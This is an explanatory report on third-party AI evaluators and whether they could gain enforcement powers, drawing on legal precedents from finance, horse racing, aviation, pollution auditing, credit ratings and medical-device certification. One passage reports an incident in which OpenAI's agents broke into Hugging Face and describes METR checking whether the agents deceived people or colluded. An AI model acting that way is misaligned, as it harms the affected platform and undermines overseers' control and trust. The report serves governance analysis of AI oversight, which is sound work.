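# Third-party AI evaluators in governance and whether they could gain enforcement powers

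## What third-party AI evaluators do and what enforcement power would mean

A third-party AI evaluator is a body outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. The best known are METR and Apollo Research, which are private, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They mostly evaluate frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, evaluators have tested models before release and checked developers' written arguments that a model is safe, and in 2026 they looked into a serious incident. Journalists and lawmakers draw on their reports. But no private evaluator can order a developer to do anything, and most of what evaluators know about the inside of these companies comes from access the companies chose to give them.

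Proposals to change this often fail to distinguish between several activities and several kinds of authority. For instance, the legal power to demand a company's records does not include the power to stop a release.

### Who counts as a third party

The term "third-party" comes from quality inspection. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, sorts audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, an organization checks itself, as when a frontier developer tests its own model and publishes the scores. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner does the checking, as when a bank tries out a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the organization.

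The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own assessment, testing the model by methods the assessor chooses, and supplementing the developer's staff where it lacks, say, a biosecurity specialist. A specialist who designs tests for a developer's internal use is more or less temporary staff, so this work probably should not make anyone much more confident in the developer's claims, even though the specialist comes from outside the company.

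Using outside evaluators is meant to avoid a conflict of interest. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, note that AI companies have much of the expertise and data but also gain the most from a favorable result. Outside firms that need repeat business from those companies have a milder version of the same conflict.

### Evaluations, audits and investigations

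An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Most are capability evaluations, which score a model on set tasks such as multiple-choice questions or open-ended problems. The score depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries to bring out the model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this capability elicitation. Evaluators adjust prompts and settings because a model may have abilities that it does not display by default. They also test how likely a model is to do a certain thing (propensity tests), attack its safeguards, and run uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have only, for example, internet search. On September 22, 2026, METR published a summary of a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude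 Opus 5.5.

Evaluations are better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling it out. The worst behavior an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluations can also overstate danger. A model may have seen the test questions in training, or a quiz about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology more than the ability to build a weapon. A developer that disputes an alarming result may therefore be right.

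An audit checks whether a claim is true or a standard is met, and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. It can cover evidence that model tests don't. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine board minutes, logs of computing use, internal incident reports and interviews with staff, among other materials. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that anyone who presents an evaluation as an audit will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

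For frontier AI those criteria are still underdeveloped, which is partly why people use the word so loosely. METR said early on that it was not an auditor. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, though they counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In a later review, METR (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was sound. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviewers doing this kind of work look for faults of reasoning, such as circular arguments or presenting a failure to find a danger as proof of safety.

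Incident investigators start from an event and try to find out what happened and why. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes what METR thinks an investigation of such a case should establish. Investigators should find out which models took part, which safeguards were running, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They should then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. To do this, they need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts,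 interview staff and search the training data. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. For a simple capability test, evaluators need much less from the developer, sometimes only a paid account.

### The kinds of evaluating body

Private nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR, for example, gets its funding from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Commercial firms sell testing, often in one specialty. For example, Irregular, a security company, evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025.

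Government institutes are public bodies set up to measure AI systems. Besides the UK's institute, there is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Thurnherr and colleagues say such institutes have access to classified information and are independent of AI companies, but require a lot of public resources. Brundage and colleagues add that governments struggle to pay and keep the right experts.

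A regulator is a public agency to which lawmakers have given authority over an industry, as the US Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over aviation. A government institute is a regulator only if it has such authority. The European AI Office has a regulatory role for general-purpose AI models in the EU. Regulators can test products themselves or buy outside expertise, as that office does from METR.

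### Five levels of power

The authority that an evaluator might hold comes in roughly five levels:

1. **Publishing findings.** The evaluator may tell the public what it found.
2. **Access by agreement.** The developer lets the evaluator see non-public models, records or staff, on terms the two negotiate.
3. **Access by law.** The evaluator has a legal right to that material, whether or not the developer consents.
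4. **Certification with legal effect.** The evaluator's yes or no changes the developer's legal position, for example by deciding whether it may sell a product.
5. **Orders or penalties.** The body can tell a developer to act or stop, or can fine it.

Enforcement power is the legal authority to compel information, order a developer to do something or impose a penalty. It begins with a legal right of access. The levels of power do not always build on one another. For example, a certifier may have no legal right to a company's records but can refuse to issue a certificate until the company opens them.

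One invented case shows the differences. A developer has published a safety policy in which it promises never to release a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluator tests the developer's newest model and concludes that it can. (Real policies are usually softer. The Frontier Model Forum describes a crossed threshold as the trigger for extra safeguards and a fresh judgment about the remaining risk, which leaves the developer more room to argue than a flat promise does.)

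An evaluator that can only publish will often do so after the model is on sale. Brundage and colleagues reported that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, who cannot try a model before then. The evaluator can publish its results, brief legislators and warn customers. This carries some legal risk, since the NTIA lists claims of copyright or contract violation among the hazards for outside researchers. The developer has no legal duty to reply, repeat the test or withdraw the model. A customer or a consumer-protection agency might sue over the broken promise and use the finding as evidence, but the evaluator has no say in whether they do.

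Access by agreement lets the evaluator reach its conclusion before release, when that conclusion is most useful. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, also work at this level. In the invented case, the evaluator can take its result to the developer's safety staff, argue for a delay and publish whatever the contract allows. The developer must keep to the contract, but it may still release the model the next morning and never invite the evaluator back.

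The Hugging Face case shows why that last possibility matters. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, and could redact non-public information from the published account, except for a general description of the terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that its investigators knew they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders next time, and that this influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

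A legal right of access would let evaluators examine a model without the developer's invitation. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest social media platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. US air crash investigators have broader rights. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can go to the crash site, read all flight logs and maintenance records, and interview the relevant staff. An AI evaluator with similar rights could demand the developer's internal test results and find out whether the developer's own scientists had already seen the model cross the line. The developer could not lawfully refuse, but it could still disagree with the evaluator's conclusion and release the model.

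With certification, a developer cannot simply ignore the evaluator's conclusion, but what it loses if refused depends on the certificate's legal effect. If the law requires a certificate for release, a developer that is refused one must fix the model, appeal, or, where the rules permit, look for another certifier. If the certificate only brings a benefit, such as protection in lawsuits, the developer may give up the benefit and release the model without it. If customers value the certificate but it has no legal effect, the evaluator has little more power than one that only publishes its findings.

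Only a body that can issue orders or penalties could act on the release directly. It could order the developer to hold the model back, or to withdraw it if it is already out, and fine the developer for delay. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to comply unless it won or got the order suspended. The 2025 incident proposal would combine this level of power with a legal right of access. A government agency could, under the proposal, collect whatever it needs to find the cause of an AI incident, and AI providers would have to make the security and safety changes it recommends.

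### Two ways to gain enforcement powers

Giving evaluators enforcement powers could mean that they issue orders themselves or that their findings lead another body to issue them. US aviation follows the second pattern. The NTSB investigates accidents but has no regulatory powers. The FAA writes any new safety rules afterward, and companies must follow them.

There are reasons to prefer that division of labor. *Beyond Training* (2026) credits aviation's separation of operators, regulators and investigators with protecting its incident reports. Otherwise, it argues, operators would tend to suppress the reports and regulators would tend to politicize them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI, in which private auditors would do the checking, and public authorities would set the rules and punish negligent or misleading audits. The division also matters for a private body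 in the United States because the Constitution limits how far government may hand its power to private organizations.

The two patterns can be similar, though, depending on how firmly the law ties the order to the finding. If a regulator reads the evaluator's report and then decides for itself, the evaluator is an adviser. If the law requires a release to be blocked after a failed audit, the evaluator has in practice decided the case, even though a public official signs the order. The developer then has a strong interest in who the evaluator is and who pays it.

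## How inspectors in finance, racing and aviation gained legal powers or were denied them

Three private or nominally private bodies in the United States can punish the businesses they inspect, which is the strongest of the five levels of power. FINRA polices stockbrokers, the PCAOB polices accounting firms, and the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority polices people who own, train and treat racehorses. Congress backed each one after a market crash or a scandal and placed it under a federal agency. Judges disagree about how tightly that agency must control a private body, and their answer will also limit the powers Congress could give a private AI evaluator.

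### Stockbrokers

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, but thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges, and the SEC had too few staff to watch them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and police their own members. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chair, compared the government's part in self-regulation to a loaded shotgun behind the door. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

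FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. It examines brokerage firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. It has no subpoena power, but it can expel a firm that refuses to hand over documents. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business, because federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA. For the same reason, a brokerage can't quit when it dislikes FINRA's demands, the way a member of an ordinary trade association can.

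The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to a federal appeals court. In 1996 the SEC also censured the self-regulator that preceded FINRA for failing to police Nasdaq dealers who had coordinated their prices, and the self-regulator agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

### Accounting firms

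Until 2002, American accountants largely oversaw themselves, and firms reviewed each other's work. Then the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misstating its profits by billions of dollars. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

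Private accounting firms audit public companies, and the PCAOB inspects those firms, every year for the largest and at least every three years for the rest. The board also writes auditing standards, and it can fine firms or bar them and their staff from auditing public companies. This is probably the closest existing model for the split between private auditors and public authorities that Brundage and colleagues want in AI.

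The SEC appoints the board's five members, approves its rules and budget, and can cancel or reduce its penalties. The Act originally let the SEC remove a member only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court assumed that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause, and held that these two layers of protection together shielded board members too much from the president. The Court struck down the limit on removing board members but left the board's powers intact.

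Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will, and in 2021 it removed the chairman. The PCAOB is much more independent of the accounting profession than the old peer-review system was, but its members now depend on the goodwill of politically appointed commissioners.

### Horse racing

The racing regulator, the newest of the three, was created in response to doping scandals and the deaths of horses at racetracks, according to American Farriers Journal's *High Court Refuses to Hear HISA Challenge*. Individual states regulated the sport until the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave national authority over thoroughbred racing to a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Five of the Authority's nine board members come from outside the industry. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) told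 the Supreme Court on the government's behalf, in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, that Congress modeled the scheme on securities regulation.

The Authority writes rules on doping, medication and track safety. It can also issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and suspensions, and sue for injunctions. For doping cases it must hire another private body, which tests horses, investigates and brings charges. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 rulings.

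Some of those rulings were harsh. The latest appeals court opinion on the Authority, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), describes a veterinarian who forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer two weeks after the ban began. The vet was fined $5,000 and barred from practice for 14 months, although the Authority accepted that the vet had bought the substance long before the ban and had not tried to use it on a horse. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

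An accused person can ask for a completely new decision from an administrative law judge and then from the FTC's commissioners. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that a trainer can lose months of work while contesting a charge.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far the US government can give its powers to private bodies. Most of it comes from two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, in agreement with miners' representatives, fix wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that businesses were regulating their own competitors. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission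 could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). As *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025) explains, courts still use a test taken from *Adkins*, under which a private body may wield government power only if it "functions subordinately" to an agency that has authority and surveillance over it.

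The Supreme Court applied this test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and it uses a private company's financial projections to work out what each carrier must pay. The Court found the company clearly subordinate to the FCC, which appointed its board, approved its budget and could review its actions afresh. The company's projections also had no legal effect until the FCC had a chance to revise them.

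That case was fairly easy because the company mostly did arithmetic for an agency that made the decision. By contrast, FINRA and the racing authority act first, and an agency may review the result later.

The federal appeals court in Washington dealt with this problem in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). A FINRA panel had ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, and ordered it to stop certain practices during its appeal. FINRA then accused Alpine of disobeying and began a fast-track case that could have led to its expulsion before any SEC review. The court held that this probably violated the doctrine, because Alpine would be out of business before the SEC reached a decision. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to seek review had passed, but let FINRA's own hearing continue.

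The *Alpine* ruling is narrower than critics of FINRA had hoped. It is preliminary, concerns expulsion through a fast-track process, and does not affect FINRA's ordinary fines. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

### The split over the racing authority

The racing cases test the doctrine more broadly. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Authority's power to write rules because the FTC could not overrule the Authority's policy choices. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view. Within weeks of the ruling, Congress amended the Act to let the FTC rewrite the rules. Every appeals court that has considered the amended Act, including the Fifth Circuit, has upheld its rulemaking provisions.

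The courts disagree about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the Authority's enforcement powers in December 2025, in an opinion by Chief Judge Sutton. It reasoned that the FTC can regulate how the Authority investigates, for instance by banning overbroad subpoenas, and can decide any penalty afresh. Sauer and colleagues defend that view with the example of a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own decision, so they argue that the Authority has in practice only made a recommendation.

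In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held the enforcement powers unconstitutional. Duncan wrote for the court that by the time the FTC reviews a penalty, the Authority may have searched someone's property, subpoenaed their records, charged them and fined them. If the accused settles, the FTC may never review the case. The opinion compares this to a town that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns stop speeding drivers and write tickets. Everyone would say the enthusiasts enforce the speed limit, even if the mayor can cancel a ticket later. The FTC also has no role when the Authority sues for an injunction, a weak point in the government's case that the jockey example avoids.

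An AI developer would probably find the Fifth Circuit's argument more useful than a jockey would. The evidence in the jockey's case is a video of a race, so the investigation burdens the jockey very little. An AI evaluator with legal powers would want internal transcripts, staff interviews and access to unreleased models. The developer might find that intrusion worse than a fine, and no later review could undo it.

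The Authority also argued that its position was much like FINRA's. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because the SEC has more ways to control FINRA:

| What the agency can do | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the racing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
| Review its penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate and sue offenders itself | Yes | No |
| Take away its enforcement role | Yes | No |
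| Remove its board members | Yes, for cause | No |

The court gave no opinion on whether FINRA itself is constitutional. It noted, however, that the courts that had earlier ruled in FINRA's favor had not considered whether a private body may hold executive power, such as the power to investigate and punish. FINRA has more government supervision than the racing authority, but its position is less secure than nearly ninety years of practice might suggest.

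The Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. In August 2026 the government and the Authority both asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. On August 28, when all the petitions were still pending, Sauer and colleagues urged the justices to take those two cases and put Oklahoma's challenge to the Sixth Circuit's ruling on hold. FBT Gibbons reported in July that the Fifth Circuit had suspended its ruling in the meantime, so the Act remained in force throughout the circuit except in Louisiana, where separate litigation blocks it. A third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, sided with the Authority in 2024, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July.

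Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, won a ruling in April 2026 against the formula the Authority had used to set its fees. Later that year, the company asked the FTC to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*).

### What a private inspector may do

Under the working rule so far, a private body may draft rules, gather facts and recommend penalties if a government agency can change the rules and decide each penalty for itself. The arrangement is safest when nothing takes effect until the agency has acted. After *Alpine*, a penalty that would close a business probably has to wait for the agency's decision. Judges still disagree about smaller penalties that take effect immediately, and about subpoenas and searches that no agency has approved.

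Congress could avoid most of the dispute by drafting the law carefully. Under a separate section of the racing act on deceptive horse sales, the Authority may only recommend that the FTC bring a case. An AI law could likewise limit an evaluator to recommending that an agency bring a case based on its findings, and could require the agency to sign any demand for records. The statute itself would have to include these controls, at least in the Fifth Circuit, which held that the FTC could not use a rule to require prior approval for a power Congress had given to the Authority.

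Certification before release would be harder to fit within the rule. If the law forbade a developer to release a model without a private evaluator's certificate, a refusal would block the release at once, before any agency had considered it. A delay of several months could seriously harm the developer in a fast-moving market, although it would not be put out of business, as Alpine would have been. An agency would need to hear appeals quickly and have enough expertise of its own to do more than approve whatever the evaluator decided.

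Private people already enforce the federal False Claims Act on a large scale by suing companies that defraud the government. But the Justice Department can take over such a suit, block a settlement or have the case dismissed. Duncan relied on those controls to distinguish these suits from the racing authority's.

Congress could instead make the inspector part of the government, but then the constitutional rules on appointing and removing officials would apply. They applied to the PCAOB's members because the parties in *Free Enterprise Fund* agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government. The Supreme Court treats a corporation as governmental if the government created it by special law, for public purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The racing authority does not meet this test because its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the Act passed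 and it chooses its own directors. As a private body, it is subject to the nondelegation doctrine instead of the appointment and removal rules. An AI evaluator like METR, which already exists and picks its own board, would be in much the same position.

The horsemen's groups also argued that the Authority let people with a stake in racing regulate their competitors, as the law in *Carter Coal* had let coal producers do. The Fifth Circuit rejected this, mainly because the Act bars people with financial interests in racehorses from the board and the groups had shown no actual self-dealing. A private AI evaluator would benefit from similar conflict-of-interest rules in its statute, especially if it recruits from the laboratories it inspects.

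The discussion so far concerns powers granted by federal law. A developer can still agree by contract to give an evaluator access and to delay a release if the evaluator objects. State constitutions set their own limits on giving power to private bodies, and some are strict. In 1997, for instance, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let a private foundation charge cotton farmers for pest control.

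### Investigators who cannot punish

The NTSB, which investigates US air crashes, is a government agency, so the private nondelegation doctrine is no obstacle to its powers. Congress created it in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also included the aviation regulator, the FAA. In 1974 Congress moved the NTSB out of the department, reasoning that investigators need to be independent of every agency whose conduct they might have to criticize. The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them.

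The NTSB can issue subpoenas, enter property and test wreckage. It does not have specialists in every type of aircraft, so it invites the airline and the manufacturer to supply technical staff. Those companies help establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions without them. Courts cannot admit the board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes cooperation somewhat less risky for companies. METR had none of these legal rights in the Hugging Face case.

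An NTSB investigation ends in recommendations. The secretary of transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for rejecting any. By the board's own count, recipients adopt about four in five of all its recommendations.

The remaining fifth can matter a great deal. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB found the fault, published it, and recommended changes to the door's locking system and vents to protect the floor. The FAA had the power to order a repair, but its head made an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 failed in the same way near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

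Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or Prudential Regulation Authority order a review of a bank or other financial firm by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the review will cover. It can appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm hire one that the regulator approves, but the firm pays either way. The firm's suppliers, such as its accountants, must give the reviewer reasonable help.

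The law gives the reviewer access, but only for one case and only at a regulator's request. The reviewer reports to the regulator, which decides whether to order changes or begin disciplinary proceedings. This arrangement would probably be easier to copy for AI than FINRA, because a government could use the staff and methods of existing evaluators without making any of them a permanent authority. But it requires a regulator with power over AI developers, and the reviewer's findings can lead to penalties only where that regulator has the power to impose them.

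That last condition mattered in the case of the Royal Bank of Scotland. In 2014 the FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory to review how the bank had treated struggling small businesses, and Promontory found widespread inappropriate treatment. The FCA published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018. That July the FCA announced it would take no disciplinary action, because most lending to businesses fell outside its rules and it saw no reasonable prospect of winning a case against the bank's senior managers.

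## What happens when the inspected company pays the inspector

A British bank pays for its own skilled-person review, and most private inspectors in other industries also get their fees from the companies they inspect. An inspector who reports bad news may lose the client. It is hard to measure how much this distorts reports, because usually nobody knows what an honest inspector would have written. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) solved that problem in India by having a second team measure the same pollution.

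### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over a false report. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while plants paid only about 24,000 for an audit, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

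The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant.
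- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of plants in both groups. The auditors had no warning that anyone might re-check the plants under the old rules. These are the approximate shares of readings over the legal limit, worked out from the paper's estimates for eight air and water pollutants:

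| | Over the limit, according to auditors | Over the limit, according to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| New rules | 33.1% | 38.5% |

The new rules cut the gap from about 29 percentage points to about 5, but some false reporting continued. For boiler dust, auditors under the old rules put 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, while the re-checks found only 19% there. Under the new rules, auditors put 39% there and the re-checks found 14%.

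Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the fall in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the Board usually issued a closure notice or had a plant's power cut off when readings exceeded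 ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay played a part, but the researchers did not randomize that timing. Duflo and colleagues also argue that higher fees alone would have done little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money. Citing the study to support paying inspectors from a common fund, without the other three changes, goes beyond what it found.

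In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. Software makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed fee. The researchers had warned that the people doing re-checks might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. J-PAL gives no figures on audit accuracy since the expansion.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The companies that sell the debt pay the agencies that rate it. Before 2008, US financial rules gave these private opinions legal force. A bank's required capital depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and some pension funds could not hold anything rated below "investment grade". The agencies therefore had the fourth level of power, certification with legal effect.

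Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, described a Senate investigation's findings on the two largest credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Between 2002 and 2007, the three biggest agencies doubled their combined revenue to more than $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex products such as securities backed by home loans. Among AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), 93% of those issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007 had fallen to junk status by April 2010.

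In emails, an S&P analyst complained of having to "massage" the subprime numbers to "preserve market share", and a Merrill Lynch banker agreed to a Moody's fee on the assumption that Moody's would keep working toward "some middle ground" on the ratings. Moody's replied that fees did not affect its analysis.

The conflict of interest does not fully explain the bad ratings. The agencies had little data on how the newer, riskier mortgages would perform, and they badly misjudged default rates. In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that predicted many more defaults, but it did not apply the model to securities it had already rated. So ignorance probably caused much of the original error, and the wish to keep clients then made it harder to correct. Buyers did not correct it either. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, concluded that major firms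 and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased the SEC's supervision of the rating agencies and told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. It did little to change who pays for ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) noted. The SEC also studied a system in which someone other than the seller would pick the agency, and reported to Congress in December 2012, but sellers still generally make that choice.

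SEC oversight of credit rating agencies has had mixed results. SEC staff now examine every registered agency each year and find breaches. According to the SEC (2025), an analyst at one large agency voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and dismissed the analyst. The SEC also bars agencies from rating any client that supplies 10% or more of their revenue, and in March 2026 it refused to exempt the agency Egan-Jones (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026). But by law the SEC cannot regulate the substance of ratings, so it can punish conflicts of interest more easily than poor ratings.

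Generous ratings may have moved to a less scrutinized part of the market. State insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital insurers must hold, and insurers own about $481 billion in privately rated assets, according to Private Equity Wire. A Columbia Business School study found that private ratings systematically understate risk (Bloomberg Law, *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says*, 2026), though some of the agencies dispute its methods. The insurance regulators' national association had earlier reviewed 109 securities its own staff had rated and found that later private ratings averaged three notches higher. It retracted that review after the industry objected, The Royal Gazette reported.

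### Breast implants

In the EU, makers of riskier medical devices must get a certificate from a notified body before selling them. A notified body is an organization, often private, that a member state has designated to certify products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, and then secretly filled implants with industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by the time the implants came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews.

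TÜV said that its task was to inspect PIP's manufacturing process and that it was never supposed to check the implants themselves (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)). French courts found TÜV liable in 2013 and cleared it in 2015. In February 2021 an appeals court ordered it to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The judges thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP was not buying the right amount of approved gel for the number of implants it made (DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)). German courts rejected claims against TÜV in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). France's highest criminal court recognized TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud.

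None of these rulings establishes that TÜV ignored problems to keep a client. The case is better evidence about the scope of the work. Patients had assumed that somebody was testing the gel, but a certifier that competes for customers has little reason to make expensive checks that the rules don't require.

The scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Under the regulation adopted in 2017, notified bodies must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. These inspections are much like Gujarat's re-checks, except that the certifier performs them and the manufacturer still chooses the certifier. It is difficult to say whether they work, because frauds on PIP's scale are rare and several years without another one would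 prove little.

### Boeing

Boeing's own employees do some of the government's inspection work. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets companies perform certification tasks on its behalf, so it needs fewer engineers of its own.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. The FAA had left much of the review of that software to Boeing, and Boeing had not made clear to the agency how powerful the software had become during development.

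Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work at large manufacturers and penalizes managers who interfere with them. The law mainly covers design approval. Each finished plane also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA took over issuing these certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

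In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA had by then been signing off every new MAX for more than four years, so replacing Boeing's inspectors with government ones was not enough to catch the defect. Just before the accident, the FAA was moving toward handing the sign-off back to Boeing, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

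Starting in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates for new MAX and 787 planes. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reported that the two sets of results were comparable after eight months of data. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue all of the certificates again (FAA, 2026).

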